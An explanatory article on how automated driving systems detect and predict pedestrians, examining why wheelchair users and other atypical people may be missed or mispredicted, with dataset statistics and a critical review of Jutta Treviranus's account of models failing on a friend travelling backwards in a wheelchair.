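# Wheelchair users, people in costume and other people whom automated cars may fail to recognise as pedestrians

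## How an automated car decides that something is a person

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a car without a person steering or braking. Much of its work is finding the people around the car and estimating where each of them will be a few seconds later. Developers train neural networks to do this using recorded drives in which human annotators have drawn a box around each object and labelled it. The networks learn to recognise people from whatever patterns those boxes contain, not from a written description of what a person looks like.

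Most of the people in such recordings are on their feet. In nuScenes, a widely used public collection of drives through Boston and Singapore, annotators marked 157,444 pedestrian boxes as moving, 46,530 as standing and 13,939 as sitting or lying down, according to a data card titled *NuScenes Dataset*. A wheelchair user, a person bent over a walker, a child inside a costume or a man who has fallen in the road looks or moves unlike the typical example. The car will not necessarily hit them, because several pieces of software process the sensor data before the car brakes, and some may handle an unusual person correctly even if another fails.

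### From sensor to brake

A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 11 metres a second. If a woman stepped off the kerb 30 metres ahead, the car would reach her in a little under three seconds.

Cameras record a pedestrian's shape and colours. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Waymo (2021), the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, said its lidar could reach 300 metres in any light. Radar measures the pedestrian's speed directly and keeps working in fog and snow. Software merges the three streams so that one sensor can correct another. In Waymo's example, lidar shows that a stop sign in the camera image is a reflection in a shop window. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2020), in *nuScenes*, found fewer laser points inside the boxes marking pedestrians than inside those marking cars, because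 cars are larger and reflect more light.

Detection turns this data into a list of objects. For each object, the detector outputs a box with a position, size and heading, and a confidence score, which is the probability the model assigns to that output being correct. Developers choose a confidence threshold, and the software discards boxes below it.

Classification attaches a label to the box, usually from a short list. IndustryWeek, in *Google's Self-Driving Cars Learn to Behave Around Children* (2015), reported that Google's cars used four labels: pedestrian, cycle, vehicle and other object. py123d's documentation, *Waymo Open Dataset*, lists almost the same object types for Waymo's public motion dataset (vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and other), though Waymo's cars may use different labels today. Many detectors produce the box and the label in a single pass, but they can still place the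 box correctly and assign the wrong label.

One detection gives only a position at one instant. Tracking links the woman's boxes from moment to moment and calculates her velocity from the change in position. Five of the seven methods that Caesar and colleagues list for a 2019 tracking contest used a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's position from its last known motion and takes a weighted average of the prediction and the new detection. Some detectors also estimate velocity themselves. For pedestrians, a lidar baseline in the same paper was off by 0.25 metres per second on average and a camera-only baseline by 0.89, a large error given that moving pedestrians in the dataset averaged 1.3.

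The next step is motion prediction, which estimates where the woman will be over the following seconds. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset for training this step. The model receives five seconds of an object's history (position, heading, velocity and category) and must predict its path for the next six. Because people can choose where to go, a model typically produces several possible paths.

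A planner then compares possible speeds and routes for the car and rejects those that bring it too close to anyone's predicted position. Wilson and colleagues describe the forecasts as the planner's primary inputs. The car brakes if the forecast shows the woman crossing the lane, but it may barely slow if the forecast shows her staying at the kerb.

Some newer systems use one network trained to do several of these steps, which makes the boundaries between them less clear. The system must still detect a person and predict where she will go, so the steps remain useful for working out what went wrong.

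### What the label changes

In the nuScenes data, the average moving car travelled at 6.6 metres per second, the average moving bicycle at 4 and the average moving pedestrian at 1.3. At those speeds they would cover about 20, 12 and 4 metres in three seconds. The tracker has already measured each object's speed, so the label matters most for predicting what the object may do next. A pedestrian can stop or turn round within a step, a cyclist needs more room to do either, and a car mostly keeps to its lane.

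Forecasting errors differ by category too. Wilson and colleagues tested a simple method that looks up similar past tracks and makes six guesses. After six seconds, its best guess was off by an average of 1.3 metres for pedestrians, 2.8 for cyclists and 5.9 for vehicles. They warn against taking the low pedestrian figure as good news. People on foot move slowly, so they cannot stray far from any guess, and a small error about a pedestrian can matter more than a large one about a car.

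An object under "other" has no typical behaviour for the model to draw on. Developers might have the software assume that it will stay put, or that it will carry on in a straight line at its present velocity. The straight-line assumption can be poor: for the vehicles, buses and motorcyclists in the Argoverse 2 forecasting data it ended 17.4 metres from the true position after six seconds, against 7.7 metres for a learned model. (Wilson and colleagues had picked scenes for their unusual motion, which makes the straight line look worse than it would on an ordinary street.)

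The labels in a dataset also limit what a forecaster trained on it can learn. Argoverse 2 has a wheelchair label in its detection dataset, but its forecasting dataset has only five types of moving object: vehicle, pedestrian, bus, cyclist and motorcyclist, so a wheelchair user must be labelled as one of these or left out.

Some systems analyse a pedestrian's body as well as assigning a label. In 2019, Dariu Gavrila's group at Delft University of Technology demonstrated a car that judged from posture whether a crossing pedestrian had noticed it, and steered around those who had not. Gavrila told Communications of the ACM, in *Finding Common Ground*, that such vehicles had until then treated pedestrians as moving dots. He considered the problem solved for one clearly visible pedestrian but far from solved in general. Waymo has published labels for 14 points on the body, from the nose down to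 the ankles, to help in understanding how pedestrians move. These cues plausibly help most with people who walk. A wheelchair user's knees and ankles give little indication of where the chair is going, and a bulky costume may hide these joints altogether.

### Where it can fail

If the detector reports no object where the woman is standing, the later steps have nothing to work on. This is called a missed detection. A miss of a tenth of a second hardly matters, since the tracker can carry its estimate across the gap, but in a full second the car travels 11 of the 30 metres. One safeguard is generic obstacle detection, which finds that something solid occupies a space without deciding what it is. This is a natural candidate for a safety requirement.

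When an automated car misclassifies an object, it detects the object but gives it the wrong label. The consequences range from none to fatal. A wheelchair user labelled "cyclist" may come to no harm, because a car should brake for a cyclist in its path just as it does for a pedestrian. The label "bollard" is more dangerous, because the car would reasonably predict that the person will not move.

The system can label a person correctly and still misjudge their motion, for example by getting their heading wrong. Caesar and colleagues report that their lidar baseline misjudged the direction pedestrians faced by 21 degrees on average, compared with 11 degrees for cars, whose fronts and sides are easier to tell apart. The camera-only baseline was off by about 73 degrees. Those are early systems, and their successors should do better. But even a perfect estimate of heading will mislead a forecaster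 that expects people to travel the way they face, if a person is moving backwards. A test of detection alone would never reveal this error, because the box and the label are both correct.

These failures can look the same to a bystander, who sees only that the car does not slow down. Telling them apart requires the system's internal records, and it matters because they need different fixes. For example, better recognition of wheelchairs does not help when the system already labels a wheelchair user correctly but predicts their movement wrongly.

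### Who counts as a pedestrian

Lawmakers and dataset builders define "pedestrian" differently, and they often disagree about whether it includes wheelchair users.

Section 467 of the California Vehicle Code, as published on FindLaw, defines a pedestrian as a person who is on foot or using a human-powered conveyance other than a bicycle, which includes a hand-propelled wheelchair. It also covers people in powered wheelchairs who, because of a physical disability, could not otherwise move about as pedestrians. Section 415, also on FindLaw, excludes their chairs from the definition of a motor vehicle. Whether someone in a powered chair is legally a pedestrian can therefore depend on a medical fact that a camera cannot record.

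Legal definitions of a pedestrian also vary with time and place. *Jermane v. Forfar*, published on Justia, concerns a California boy who was crossing a street face down on a four-wheel scooter, pushing with one foot. The trial judge told the jury that the boy was not legally a pedestrian, an instruction his side challenged on appeal. The judge was applying the law of 1948, and today's wording about human-powered conveyances would seem to cover him. Portland's city code goes further and counts people operating pushcarts, people on skateboards and riders of bicycles with wheels under 14 inches as pedestrians.

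Dataset builders write their definitions for annotators, who must assign each figure in a video frame to exactly one class. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) defines a "person" as a human who would rely mainly on their legs to move, and a "rider" as one who depends on a device. The "rider" class includes wheelchair users, motorcyclists, people on horseback and the drivers of convertibles. In Argoverse's *Sensor Dataset*, the documentation for the detection part of Argoverse 2, the first criterion is whether the person is driving or riding a vehicle.

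| Rule | Seated person | Wheelchair user | Person pushing a bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Vehicle Code, from FindLaw | No rule on posture; the test is "afoot" | Pedestrian, with a disability condition for powered chairs | Pedestrian, on the plain meaning of "afoot" |
| Cityscapes, from Cordts and colleagues | Person | Rider | Person |
| nuScenes, from Caesar and colleagues | Pedestrian, with an attribute for sitting or lying down | Separate label, absent from the detection and tracking tasks | No explicit rule; probably a pedestrian beside a riderless bicycle |
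| Argoverse 2, from Argoverse | Pedestrian | Separate label for the chair; the occupant's label is unclear | Pedestrian, since a "bicyclist" must be riding |

Argoverse has a "wheelchair" label for a chair with wheels used by a person who cannot walk, and a "wheeled rider" label for anyone riding or being carried by a wheeled device. The definitions do not make clear whether a person in a wheelchair counts as a wheeled rider, a pedestrian or simply part of the wheelchair's box. Annotators also labelled only objects within five metres of the drivable area, so a man sitting on his porch may have no box.

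*Mixed Signals* (2025), another driving dataset, defines pedestrians more narrowly, as individuals travelling on foot, which read literally excludes wheelchair users. Annotators can avoid the problem by labelling the person and the object separately, then recording how they are related. ASAM, a standards body for the vehicle industry, includes such relations in what annotators can record, and gives a pedestrian and a bicycle as its example. With this method, an annotator would not have to decide whether a woman walking her bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

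None of these definitions is wrong for its purpose, but problems arise when someone treats a result based on one as if it were based on another. A detector trained on Cityscapes is correct by that dataset's standard when it labels a wheelchair user "rider". If a developer then programmed the car to give way only to the "person" class, the developer would have departed from California's definition even though the detector had made no labelling error.

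### Counting the rare labels

The full nuScenes name for the wheelchair label is "human.pedestrian.wheelchair", so its designers did file wheelchair users under pedestrians. The data card gives these counts for the human labels:

| nuScenes label | Boxes | Class in the detection task |
|---|---:|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | Pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | Pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | Pedestrian |
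| Stroller | 1,072 | None |
| Police officer | 727 | Pedestrian |
| Wheelchair | 503 | None |
| Personal mobility | 395 | None |

There are 414 adult boxes for every wheelchair box, and the total of 503 wheelchair boxes overstates how many different wheelchair users appear. Annotators labelled two frames per second in 20-second scenes, so one wheelchair user who stays in view for a whole scene accounts for 40 boxes, and thirteen such people would account for more than all 503.

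Caesar and colleagues explain that for the nuScenes detection test they merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Children and police officers also fall far below that number but were merged into the pedestrian class, so rarity alone cannot explain the removal of wheelchair users, who presumably looked too different to merge. A detector can therefore miss every wheelchair user in the test without losing points.

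Careless labelling is not an obvious explanation for the low numbers. The company Scale AI labelled the data and has not documented its quality checks, but *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset's own team then checked the class of every tracked object by hand.

Argoverse 2, a later dataset, was designed to cover rare objects better. Wilson and colleagues report that 26 of its 30 categories have at least 6,000 boxes. Wheelchair ranks 26th by frequency, making it the rarest category to reach that number. Each drive lasts 15 seconds and has ten labelled frames per second, so 6,000 boxes could come from as few as 40 people. The Cityscapes labels don't allow a comparable count because they group wheelchair users with every other kind of rider.

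### Miss rate and average precision

Researchers mostly report detection results with two measures. Suppose five people are in view and a detector returns six boxes, listed here from most to least confident.

| Confidence | Is a person there? | People found so far | Precision so far |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1 of 5 | 100% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 2 of 5 | 100% |
| 0.70 | No, a signpost | 2 of 5 | 67% |
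| 0.60 | Yes | 3 of 5 | 75% |
| 0.40 | No, a shadow | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 0.30 | Yes | 4 of 5 | 67% |

Miss rate is the share of people the detector fails to find. With the threshold at 0.5 the system keeps the first four boxes, finds three people and misses two, a miss rate of 40%. Lower the threshold to 0.25 and the miss rate falls to 20%, at the price of a second false alarm. A miss rate therefore means little without the threshold, or the number of false alarms, that goes with it. (Forecasting researchers use the same term for something else. For Wilson and colleagues it is the share of cases in which none of the predicted paths ends within two metres of the truth.)

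Average precision sums up performance over all thresholds. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of people found. In the example, take the precision at the moment the detector finds each person, count zero for the person it never finds, and average: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) / 5, or about 68%. The formula that Wilson and colleagues use reads precision off at 101 levels of recall instead:

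AP = (1/101) × Σ p(r), for r = 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1

Here p(r) is the best precision the detector reaches at recall r or higher, and the example scores 69%. The score also depends on how close a box must be to the true position to count as correct. The lidar baseline in nuScenes scored 49.9% on pedestrians when boxes had to be within half a metre and 66.8% when they had to be within four metres. The published figure of 59.7% is the average of the scores at four such distances.

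Researchers compute average precision separately for each label, which makes scores for rare labels easy to misread. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025) lists an older lidar detector, CenterPoint, at 46.5% for pedestrians and 0.5% for wheelchairs on Argoverse 2. A low wheelchair score can mean that CenterPoint fails to detect wheelchair users, or that it draws good boxes around them but labels them "pedestrian", in which case a car might well still stop. The score alone therefore does not show that CenterPoint overlooks nearly every wheelchair user.

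Such scores also do not transfer well between datasets. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) reports that CenterPoint averaged 30.2% on the rare classes of Argoverse 2 and 3.5% on those of nuScenes, and suggests that this is probably because Argoverse 2 has more examples. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in which classes count as rare, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the extra examples.

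## The reported test with a wheelchair user who travels backwards

Detection scores for wheelchairs depend on who was in the street when the recording car drove past, and few of those people will have been rolling backwards. In *We Count*, a 2020 talk to a workshop of the web-standards body W3C, Jutta Treviranus described testing that case. She is a professor at OCAD University in Toronto, where she founded the Inclusive Design Research Centre.

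In 2015, she said, she tested machine-learning models that guide automated vehicles at intersections. She gave them what she called an anomalous scenario, a friend who crosses intersections by pushing her wheelchair backwards. The friend gets where she is going, but her path is very erratic. All the models directed the vehicle to proceed, which would have run the friend over. The developers told her to come back when the models were more mature and had been trained on more data about wheelchair users at intersections. When she returned, the models had been trained on a great deal of such data, but they still directed the vehicle to proceed, this time "with greater confidence".

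No car hit anyone. In an earlier account, Treviranus said that she had presented "a capture" of her friend to the models, so the collision is what would have happened if a car had acted on their output. She called the episode her "pivotal moment of alarm" and used it to open a wider argument about how statistical methods treat people far from the average. Such a talk would not normally describe methods in as much detail as a research paper.

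### Two explanations for the failure

According to Treviranus, the data had made the models confident that people in wheelchairs move forward. If so, the models detected the wheelchair but predicted its motion wrongly. Suppose a woman is three metres from the car's lane with her back to it, and pushes herself backwards at 1.5 metres per second. She reaches the lane in two seconds. A model that predicts she will travel the way she faces would place her six metres from the lane by then, so the planner would have no predicted conflict to brake for.

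According to Treviranus, the developers said the failure happened because their models were not yet smart enough to recognise people in wheelchairs. That would be a missed detection or a misclassification, and the usual remedy for either is more labelled examples.

The failure in the retest fits Treviranus's explanation better than the developers'. If recognition had been the only problem, models trained on many more examples of wheelchair users should have been more likely to stop. But the newer models may still have failed to recognise her friend for some other reason. Telling which explanation is right would require a log of what the models detected and predicted.

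### What Treviranus wrote before 2020

Three years before the talk, Treviranus (2017) described a friend, Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes himself backwards in his wheelchair with his feet. Her two-page article in the Canadian magazine Transportation Talk, *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, did not mention a test. Adam moves faster than most pedestrians, cranes his neck to see behind him and does not keep to a straight line. At intersections, a well-meaning stranger may doubt his competence, grab the wheelchair, turn it round and push him back onto the pavement. She argued that since most people who don't know Adam misjudge him, machines were unlikely to do better.

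That is a prediction, but if the 2015 date is right, she had already watched models fail in this way, and a reader would expect her to mention it in an article on this subject. She may have left it out because the article is short, or because the developers let her in on condition that she kept quiet. She may also have run the test after writing the article and later misremembered the year, since 2015 appears in the 2020 talk but not in the surviving quotations from her earlier account. The omission raises a question about the date, but it is not evidence that she made the test up.

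In the same article Treviranus announced a "race to the edge", in which universities and colleges would write secret tests to find out which machine-learning systems could handle atypical people and requests. The race was to begin that October, with results on a public website. She wrote that the most popular developers had expressed interest. She evidently had contacts in the industry and was thinking about tests of this sort, but she did not connect the race with any trial involving a wheelchair.

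A thesis by Treviranus (2018), dated July, has a section called "Automated vehicles and the outliers", followed by one with nearly the same title as the 2017 article. If she wrote a fuller account of the test, it would probably be there.

Treviranus described the test in an article published online in October 2018, *Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter Is Not Better*. Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019) quote her description at length in *Disability, Bias, and AI*, a report from the AI Now Institute at New York University. As in her 2020 account, all the models would have run her friend over, the developers called the models immature, and the smarter models later did the same with greater confidence. Whittaker and colleagues also thank Treviranus for her edits, so she probably had a chance to correct the passage.

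Treviranus observed what the models did and inferred the reason. In 2018 she wrote "I can only presume" that they had relied on the average behaviour of wheelchairs, but by 2020 she stated the data's effect on them as fact. She did not mention any new evidence about the models, so the more cautious 2018 wording is the better guide.

Two other documents from 2019 contain similar material but not the story itself. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson et al., 2019) reports on a workshop of 40 disability advocates, researchers and practitioners held in October 2018, the month Treviranus's article appeared online. Treviranus is one of the paper's nine authors. One participant described a friend who uses a wheelchair and moves backwards with their feet, and the paper calls recognising such people a matter of life and death. It does not name the participant,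 who may or may not have been Treviranus, and it mentions no test. This omission is only weak evidence against the story, because the paper's purpose was to collect the risks that participants had raised.

The other document, Treviranus (2019), *AI som inte diskriminerar* ("AI that does not discriminate"), is a set of slides from a talk in Sweden in June 2019. The slides go from her moment of alarm to "Alice and the unexpected", and then to "Smarter is not always better". They do not describe the test, but she probably told the audience about it, because the 2020 talk follows much the same order.

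It is unclear from the accounts whether Alice and Adam are the same person. The friend in the test is "she" and Adam is "he". Treviranus may know two people who travel this way, or she may have changed a name and a pronoun to protect someone's privacy.

### How other people retold it

Ian Moura's *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a brief for the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, retells the story and cites only the 2018 article for it. Moura fairly calls it "anecdotal evidence", but several details differ from the article. Moura describes one model instead of multiple models, and adds that the system "failed to recognize her as a person" as well as deciding to drive on.

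The added detail changes the explanation of the failure from a wrong prediction to a wrong label or no detection at all. Moura may have found this detail in a part of the 2018 article that Whittaker and colleagues did not quote. Or Moura may have mistaken the developers' excuse, that their models could not yet recognise people in wheelchairs, for something Treviranus had observed.

Moura also leaves out the retest. She repeats the developers' assurance that the model would improve once it had seen more images of wheelchair users, and treats this as a sign that disabled people had not been a priority in the original training data. A reader of the brief alone would think nobody had tried adding more images, but in Treviranus's account the developers tried it and it failed. The omission is odd, because Moura warns elsewhere against relying on "more data" and cites Whittaker and colleagues, who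 quote the retest in full.

Nonprofit Quarterly later reprinted Moura's sentence about the test without the word "anecdotal". It used the sentence to support a claim that self-driving cars in general do not always recognise disabled people as people, although the test involved only unnamed models.

According to the Austin Monitor, Megan Lawrence of Microsoft told an audience at the South by Southwest conference that autonomous vehicles in Toronto had run into people in wheelchairs because nobody had programmed the cars to recognise them as pedestrians. The article gives no date for these collisions and identifies no company or victim. Lawrence helped to organise the workshop behind the AI Now report, and Treviranus works in Toronto, so the story may have been an altered account of Treviranus's test, with real cars in place of the models, but this is a guess. Without further details, Lawrence's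 remark is not enough to establish that the collisions happened or to corroborate the test.

| Account | The friend | First test | Retest | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treviranus, 2017 article | Adam, "he" | None; predicts trouble | None | Developers discard unusual data |
| Treviranus's 2018 article, quoted by Whittaker and colleagues | Unnamed, "she" | All models run her over | Same, with greater confidence | "I can only presume" |
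| Trewin and colleagues, 2019 | A participant's friend, "they" | None | None | None |
| Treviranus, 2019 slides | "Alice" | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Treviranus, 2020 talk | Unnamed, "she" | All models proceed; dated 2015 | Same, with greater confidence | Stated as fact |
| Moura, 2022 | Unnamed, "she" | One model proceeds and does not recognise her as a person | Omitted | Choices made in design and training |

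### The missing details

None of these accounts names the developers or the models, or gives the number of models tested. "All the models" could mean a dozen systems from rival companies or three versions of one team's network. Versions of one network would probably have learned from much the same recordings and so would tend to make the same mistakes. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence of a general problem than agreement among rival systems.

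It is also unclear what kind of models Treviranus tested. A model that only detects or forecasts does not decide whether to proceed, so either the models included some planning, or someone turned their output into a decision by a rule that the accounts do not describe.

Whether the input was a photograph or a video matters even more, and the accounts describe it differently. Treviranus wrote of "a capture", Whittaker and colleagues of footage and Moura of "visual captures". A photograph contains no movement, so a model could only guess her friend's direction from the way the chair faced, and almost any model would get that wrong, as would most people. A video would show the chair moving backwards. A model that still expected it to go forwards would have a much more serious fault, because it would be giving more weight to what it learned in training than to the movement in the video. Neither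 input would reproduce the data available to a car with lidar and radar, which can measure how fast the wheelchair is approaching whichever way it faces.

None of the accounts mentions a comparison. Treviranus does not say whether the same models stopped for a wheelchair user moving forwards, or for somebody on foot. The developers called the first models immature, so those models may have failed to stop for anyone. Attributing the failure to the backward movement would require knowing that the models stopped when the same person crossed the same intersection moving forwards.

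The number of trials is also missing. If Treviranus ran three independent trials and the models failed all of them, their true failure rate could still be well below 100%. Models that fail 37% of the time would fail three trials in a row about once in twenty tests (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Ten failures out of ten would be much stronger evidence, because models that fail 74% of the time would produce that result equally rarely, so a rate much below 74% would be hard to believe.

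"Greater confidence" is the hardest phrase in the story to interpret. These models may have had several outputs, each with its own confidence score. If the score belonged to the label "wheelchair", a rise would be an improvement, even though the car still failed to stop. If it belonged to the predicted path or the decision to proceed, the newer models were giving a mistake a higher score. Treviranus may also have used the phrase loosely, to mean that the models seemed to hesitate less. She gives no figures, so the rise could have been from 60% to 95% or from 90% to 91%.

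Finally, the developers may have changed more than the training data between the two visits. The "more mature" models could have had a different design, better cameras or a planner tuned to brake less often for false alarms, any of which could affect how readily a model drives on. Treviranus does not say how long she waited before the retest or whether she used the same recording.

### How far to rely on it

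Treviranus is a first-hand witness with relevant expertise, and her 2018 and 2020 accounts agree on the main events. A forecasting model whose training data showed wheelchairs moving only forwards could easily make this error. It is reasonable to believe that she showed some models a recording of a friend travelling backwards, that they chose to drive on, and that later versions did the same. That is enough to justify testing for the problem, and a developer who had never tried the scenario would have no good reason to dismiss the problem.

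But she is the only witness. Whittaker and colleagues and Moura both rely on the 2018 article, and Nonprofit Quarterly relies on Moura, so none of them independently supports her account. If the 2015 date is right, the earliest detailed account came about three years after the first test.

The story is of little use as a measurement. It gives no failure rate for wheelchair users, whether or not they travel backwards, and no way to compare one company's system with another's. It also cannot show that the extra data caused the higher confidence. Directly after quoting the story, Whittaker and colleagues conclude that no amount of additional data can solve the problem. One test of unnamed models cannot support such a broad claim, whatever other arguments there are for it.

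The test is also weak evidence about cars now on the road. The models date from about 2015, before the release of nuScenes or Argoverse 2, and developers have since replaced much of the software. Current systems may handle the scenario well, or they may still have the same fault.

A small experiment could test the two explanations. A developer could use cameras, lidar and radar to record one person crossing an intersection in a wheelchair, forwards and then backwards, at the same speed and along the same line, and then run both recordings through the same software. The logs would show the box, the label, the measured velocity and the predicted path at each moment. If the software labelled her correctly both times but predicted the wrong direction only when she travelled backwards, Treviranus's explanation would be right for that system. If the box disappeared or the label changed, the developers'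 explanation would be better.

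## Why more training data can make a wrong prediction more confident

Treviranus explained the failed retest by saying that the new recordings had made the models predict with more confidence that people in wheelchairs move forwards. This could happen even if the software had no fault. If nearly all of a model's examples show wheelchair users moving forwards, adding more such examples raises the probability it gives to forward movement, even for the rare person who moves backwards.

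### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real car. Suppose a model has one task, to give the probability that a wheelchair user will move forwards. Before training, it treats every possible share of forward-movers, from none to all, as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n examples of people who all moved forwards, the probability that the next person will do the same is:

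P(forwards) = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

With 10 examples, the probability of forwards is 11/12, or 0.917. With 1,000, it is 1,001/1,002, or 0.999. In odds, the first model starts at 11 to 1 in favour of forwards and the second at 1,001 to 1.

Now suppose a woman pushes herself backwards towards the road, and each sensor frame independently favours "backwards" by 3 to 1. Each frame then divides the odds on "forwards" by three. The first model needs three frames before "backwards" becomes the more likely answer, because 3² is 9 and 3³ is 27. The second needs seven, because 3⁶ is 729 and 3⁷ is 2,187. At 10 frames a second, the difference is 0.4 seconds, in which a car doing 30 mph covers about 5.4 metres.

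The delay grows slowly with the number of forward examples, and a million of them would raise it to only 13 frames. But real frames are not independent, because two frames a tenth of a second apart share many of the same errors. If every second frame added nothing new, the gap between the two models would double to 0.8 seconds.

The second model is better for most wheelchair users, because a few misleading frames will not make the car brake for someone who is moving away. It may also be well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. If one wheelchair user in a thousand travels backwards, a confidence of 0.999 is correct on average, but the errors all affect the few people who travel backwards.

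Adding one of those people to the data changes little. With 999 forward examples and one backward, the probability of "forwards" drops from 0.999 to 0.998, which saves a single frame. A model that predicts average velocity would barely change either. If everyone moves at 1.5 metres per second, the average forward velocity drops from 1.5 to 1.497.

The rare example counts for much more if the model can use visible cues, such as the pushing feet and craned neck that Treviranus described in Adam. Suppose five of the 1,000 people in the data showed both cues, and four moved forwards and one backwards. A model that counted such people separately would start with a probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 0.71, that the person was moving forwards, and one frame would be enough to reverse the prediction.

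A neural network has to learn from its data which cues matter. If the only person travelling backward in the data also wore a red coat, the coat would predict her direction just as accurately as her feet did. The network would need examples of several people travelling backward in different clothes to distinguish the two cues.

### Quantity and coverage

The quantity of data is the number of examples, and its coverage is the range of situations they include. Another 10,000 recordings of people wheeling themselves forwards would greatly increase the quantity but barely improve the coverage of direction. Recordings of just ten people who travel backwards would improve that coverage much more, even though they add few examples.

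Recording ordinary driving is a slow way to collect unusual cases. In her Lund University doctoral thesis, *Modelling Pedestrians in Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Priisalu (2023) describes recorded traffic as monotonous, with pedestrians mostly on pavements and cars mostly on streets. She asks how to model behaviour that everyone knows exists but that rarely appears in the data.

The labels can also hide a lack of backward travellers. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) say in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* that existing mobility-aid datasets record only that a wheelchair is present, not what kind it is. Their own test set of 467 images adds the kind of chair, but a still image cannot record which way the chair is moving. To count the backward travellers in a dataset, a developer would probably have to compute the number from the tracks or watch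 the recordings.

There is good evidence that more training data helps on average. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from Waymo, used about 500,000 hours of driving and found that performance improved as a power law of the computing used in training, so each doubling of computing brings a roughly constant proportional gain. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a model trained to imitate recorded driving gained little after about 20,000 scenes. The second study was far smaller, so this limit may not apply to a company with Waymo's data.

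We can't learn much about rare people from either result, because the average error can fall even if predictions for them don't improve. Suppose predictions for 999 pedestrians are off by 1.3 metres after six seconds, the average error of Wilson and colleagues' simple forecaster. The thousandth pedestrian travels backwards at 1.5 metres per second, but the model predicts that she will move forwards at the same speed. After six seconds that prediction is off by 18 metres, yet the average error is only 1.32 metres. Correcting the prediction for her would lower the average by less than two centimetres.

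Accuracy on a rare group can catch up if the group appears in the training data. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) trained image classifiers on deliberately unbalanced sets of small photographs. Accuracy on the minority lagged at first but later caught up, on new images as well as on the training set. At the most extreme imbalance, 1%, this took 157% extra training for one network and 280% for another. More training can therefore solve the problem when the examples exist, but a developer who stops once the overall score looks good will stop too early for the minority.

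### Overconfidence about unfamiliar kinds

In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks on photographs of 383 specific kinds of things, to sort them into 25 broad categories such as dog, bird and wheeled vehicle. They then tested the networks on kinds from the same categories that were not in the training photographs. On familiar kinds, a standard network was right 91.0% of the time, with an average confidence of 93.4%. On unfamiliar kinds, its accuracy fell to 60.7%, but its confidence fell only to 82.3%.

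The researchers also degraded the familiar photographs, for example by blurring them, until accuracy had dropped by the same amount. Confidence then fell by 18.6 points, compared with 10.8 for the unfamiliar kinds. A sharp picture of a woman wheeling herself backwards is more like the unfamiliar kinds, because the image itself has no visible flaw.

Su and colleagues also separated coverage from quantity. They kept the number of photographs in each category fixed and varied how many kinds the photographs showed:

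| Kinds per category | Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds | Extra calibration error on unfamiliar kinds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 26.1% | 30.6 points |
| 2 | 35.9% | 28.9 points |
| 3 | 44.4% | 23.8 points |
| 4 | 45.8% | 22.6 points |

Without a single additional photograph, the networks became more accurate and less overconfident. In the main experiment, where the number of kinds varied widely, the network had learned from 117 kinds of dog and was right about 96.0% of unfamiliar ones. It had learned from three kinds of big cat and was right about 5.3% of the others. (There was also a separate "cat" category, which may have attracted many of them.)

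This is the best recent evidence for the mechanism, but it concerns photographs of animals and objects, not people moving through traffic. The networks were also trained from scratch. The gap was smaller, 12.8 points instead of 19.2, for a network already trained on a large general collection, and many developers start from such networks. Confidence did fall on unfamiliar kinds, but by too little. Su and colleagues did not test whether confidence rises between two versions of a model, which is what Treviranus reported.

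Overconfidence can also differ between groups of people. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) examined a model that made predictions from survey data. The model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 1.7 percentage points in one demographic group and by 11.6 in another. A developer could check for the same pattern among pedestrians by measuring calibration separately for wheelchair users.

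Measuring a model's accuracy for wheelchair users as a group would still miss the woman who travels backwards in her wheelchair. If the model is wrong only about her, out of a thousand wheelchair users, it scores 99.9% for the group. Treviranus objected in her 2020 talk that the usual tests for bias compare groups with clear boundaries, whereas disabled people have only their distance from the average in common in the data.

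In the conference abstract *Outlier bias*, Shiloh Deitz of Rutgers University calls this problem "outlier bias", meaning non-systematic errors that arise because AI handles individuality, context and exceptions badly. Researchers usually use "bias" for systematic errors that harm a group. Deitz's examples include wheelchair riders, people with service animals and people walking with bicycles. The term is useful because it draws attention to errors that group averages conceal. These errors look non-systematic across a population, but they would be systematic for the woman travelling backwards, since the car would make the same mistake at every crossing.

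Deitz herself used two models to find kerb ramps in nine urban areas of the United States. The better one was 88% accurate, though its accuracy varied somewhat between places in ways she could not have predicted. She proposes that people examine such errors one by one and describe them in detail. She acknowledges that this is slow, but there may be no faster statistical method for a case with one example in a thousand.

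### What measured velocity can correct

A car does not have to guess which way a wheelchair is going if it can measure the movement. This is the strongest objection to the worked example, which assumed weak evidence of 3 to 1 per frame. Even the early lidar baseline in nuScenes, which had an average error of 0.25 metres per second, would leave little doubt about the direction of someone moving at 1.5 metres per second. If each frame favoured "backwards" by 100 to 1, the model with 10 examples would need one frame and the model with 1,000 would need two. The extra frame would take a tenth of a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres.

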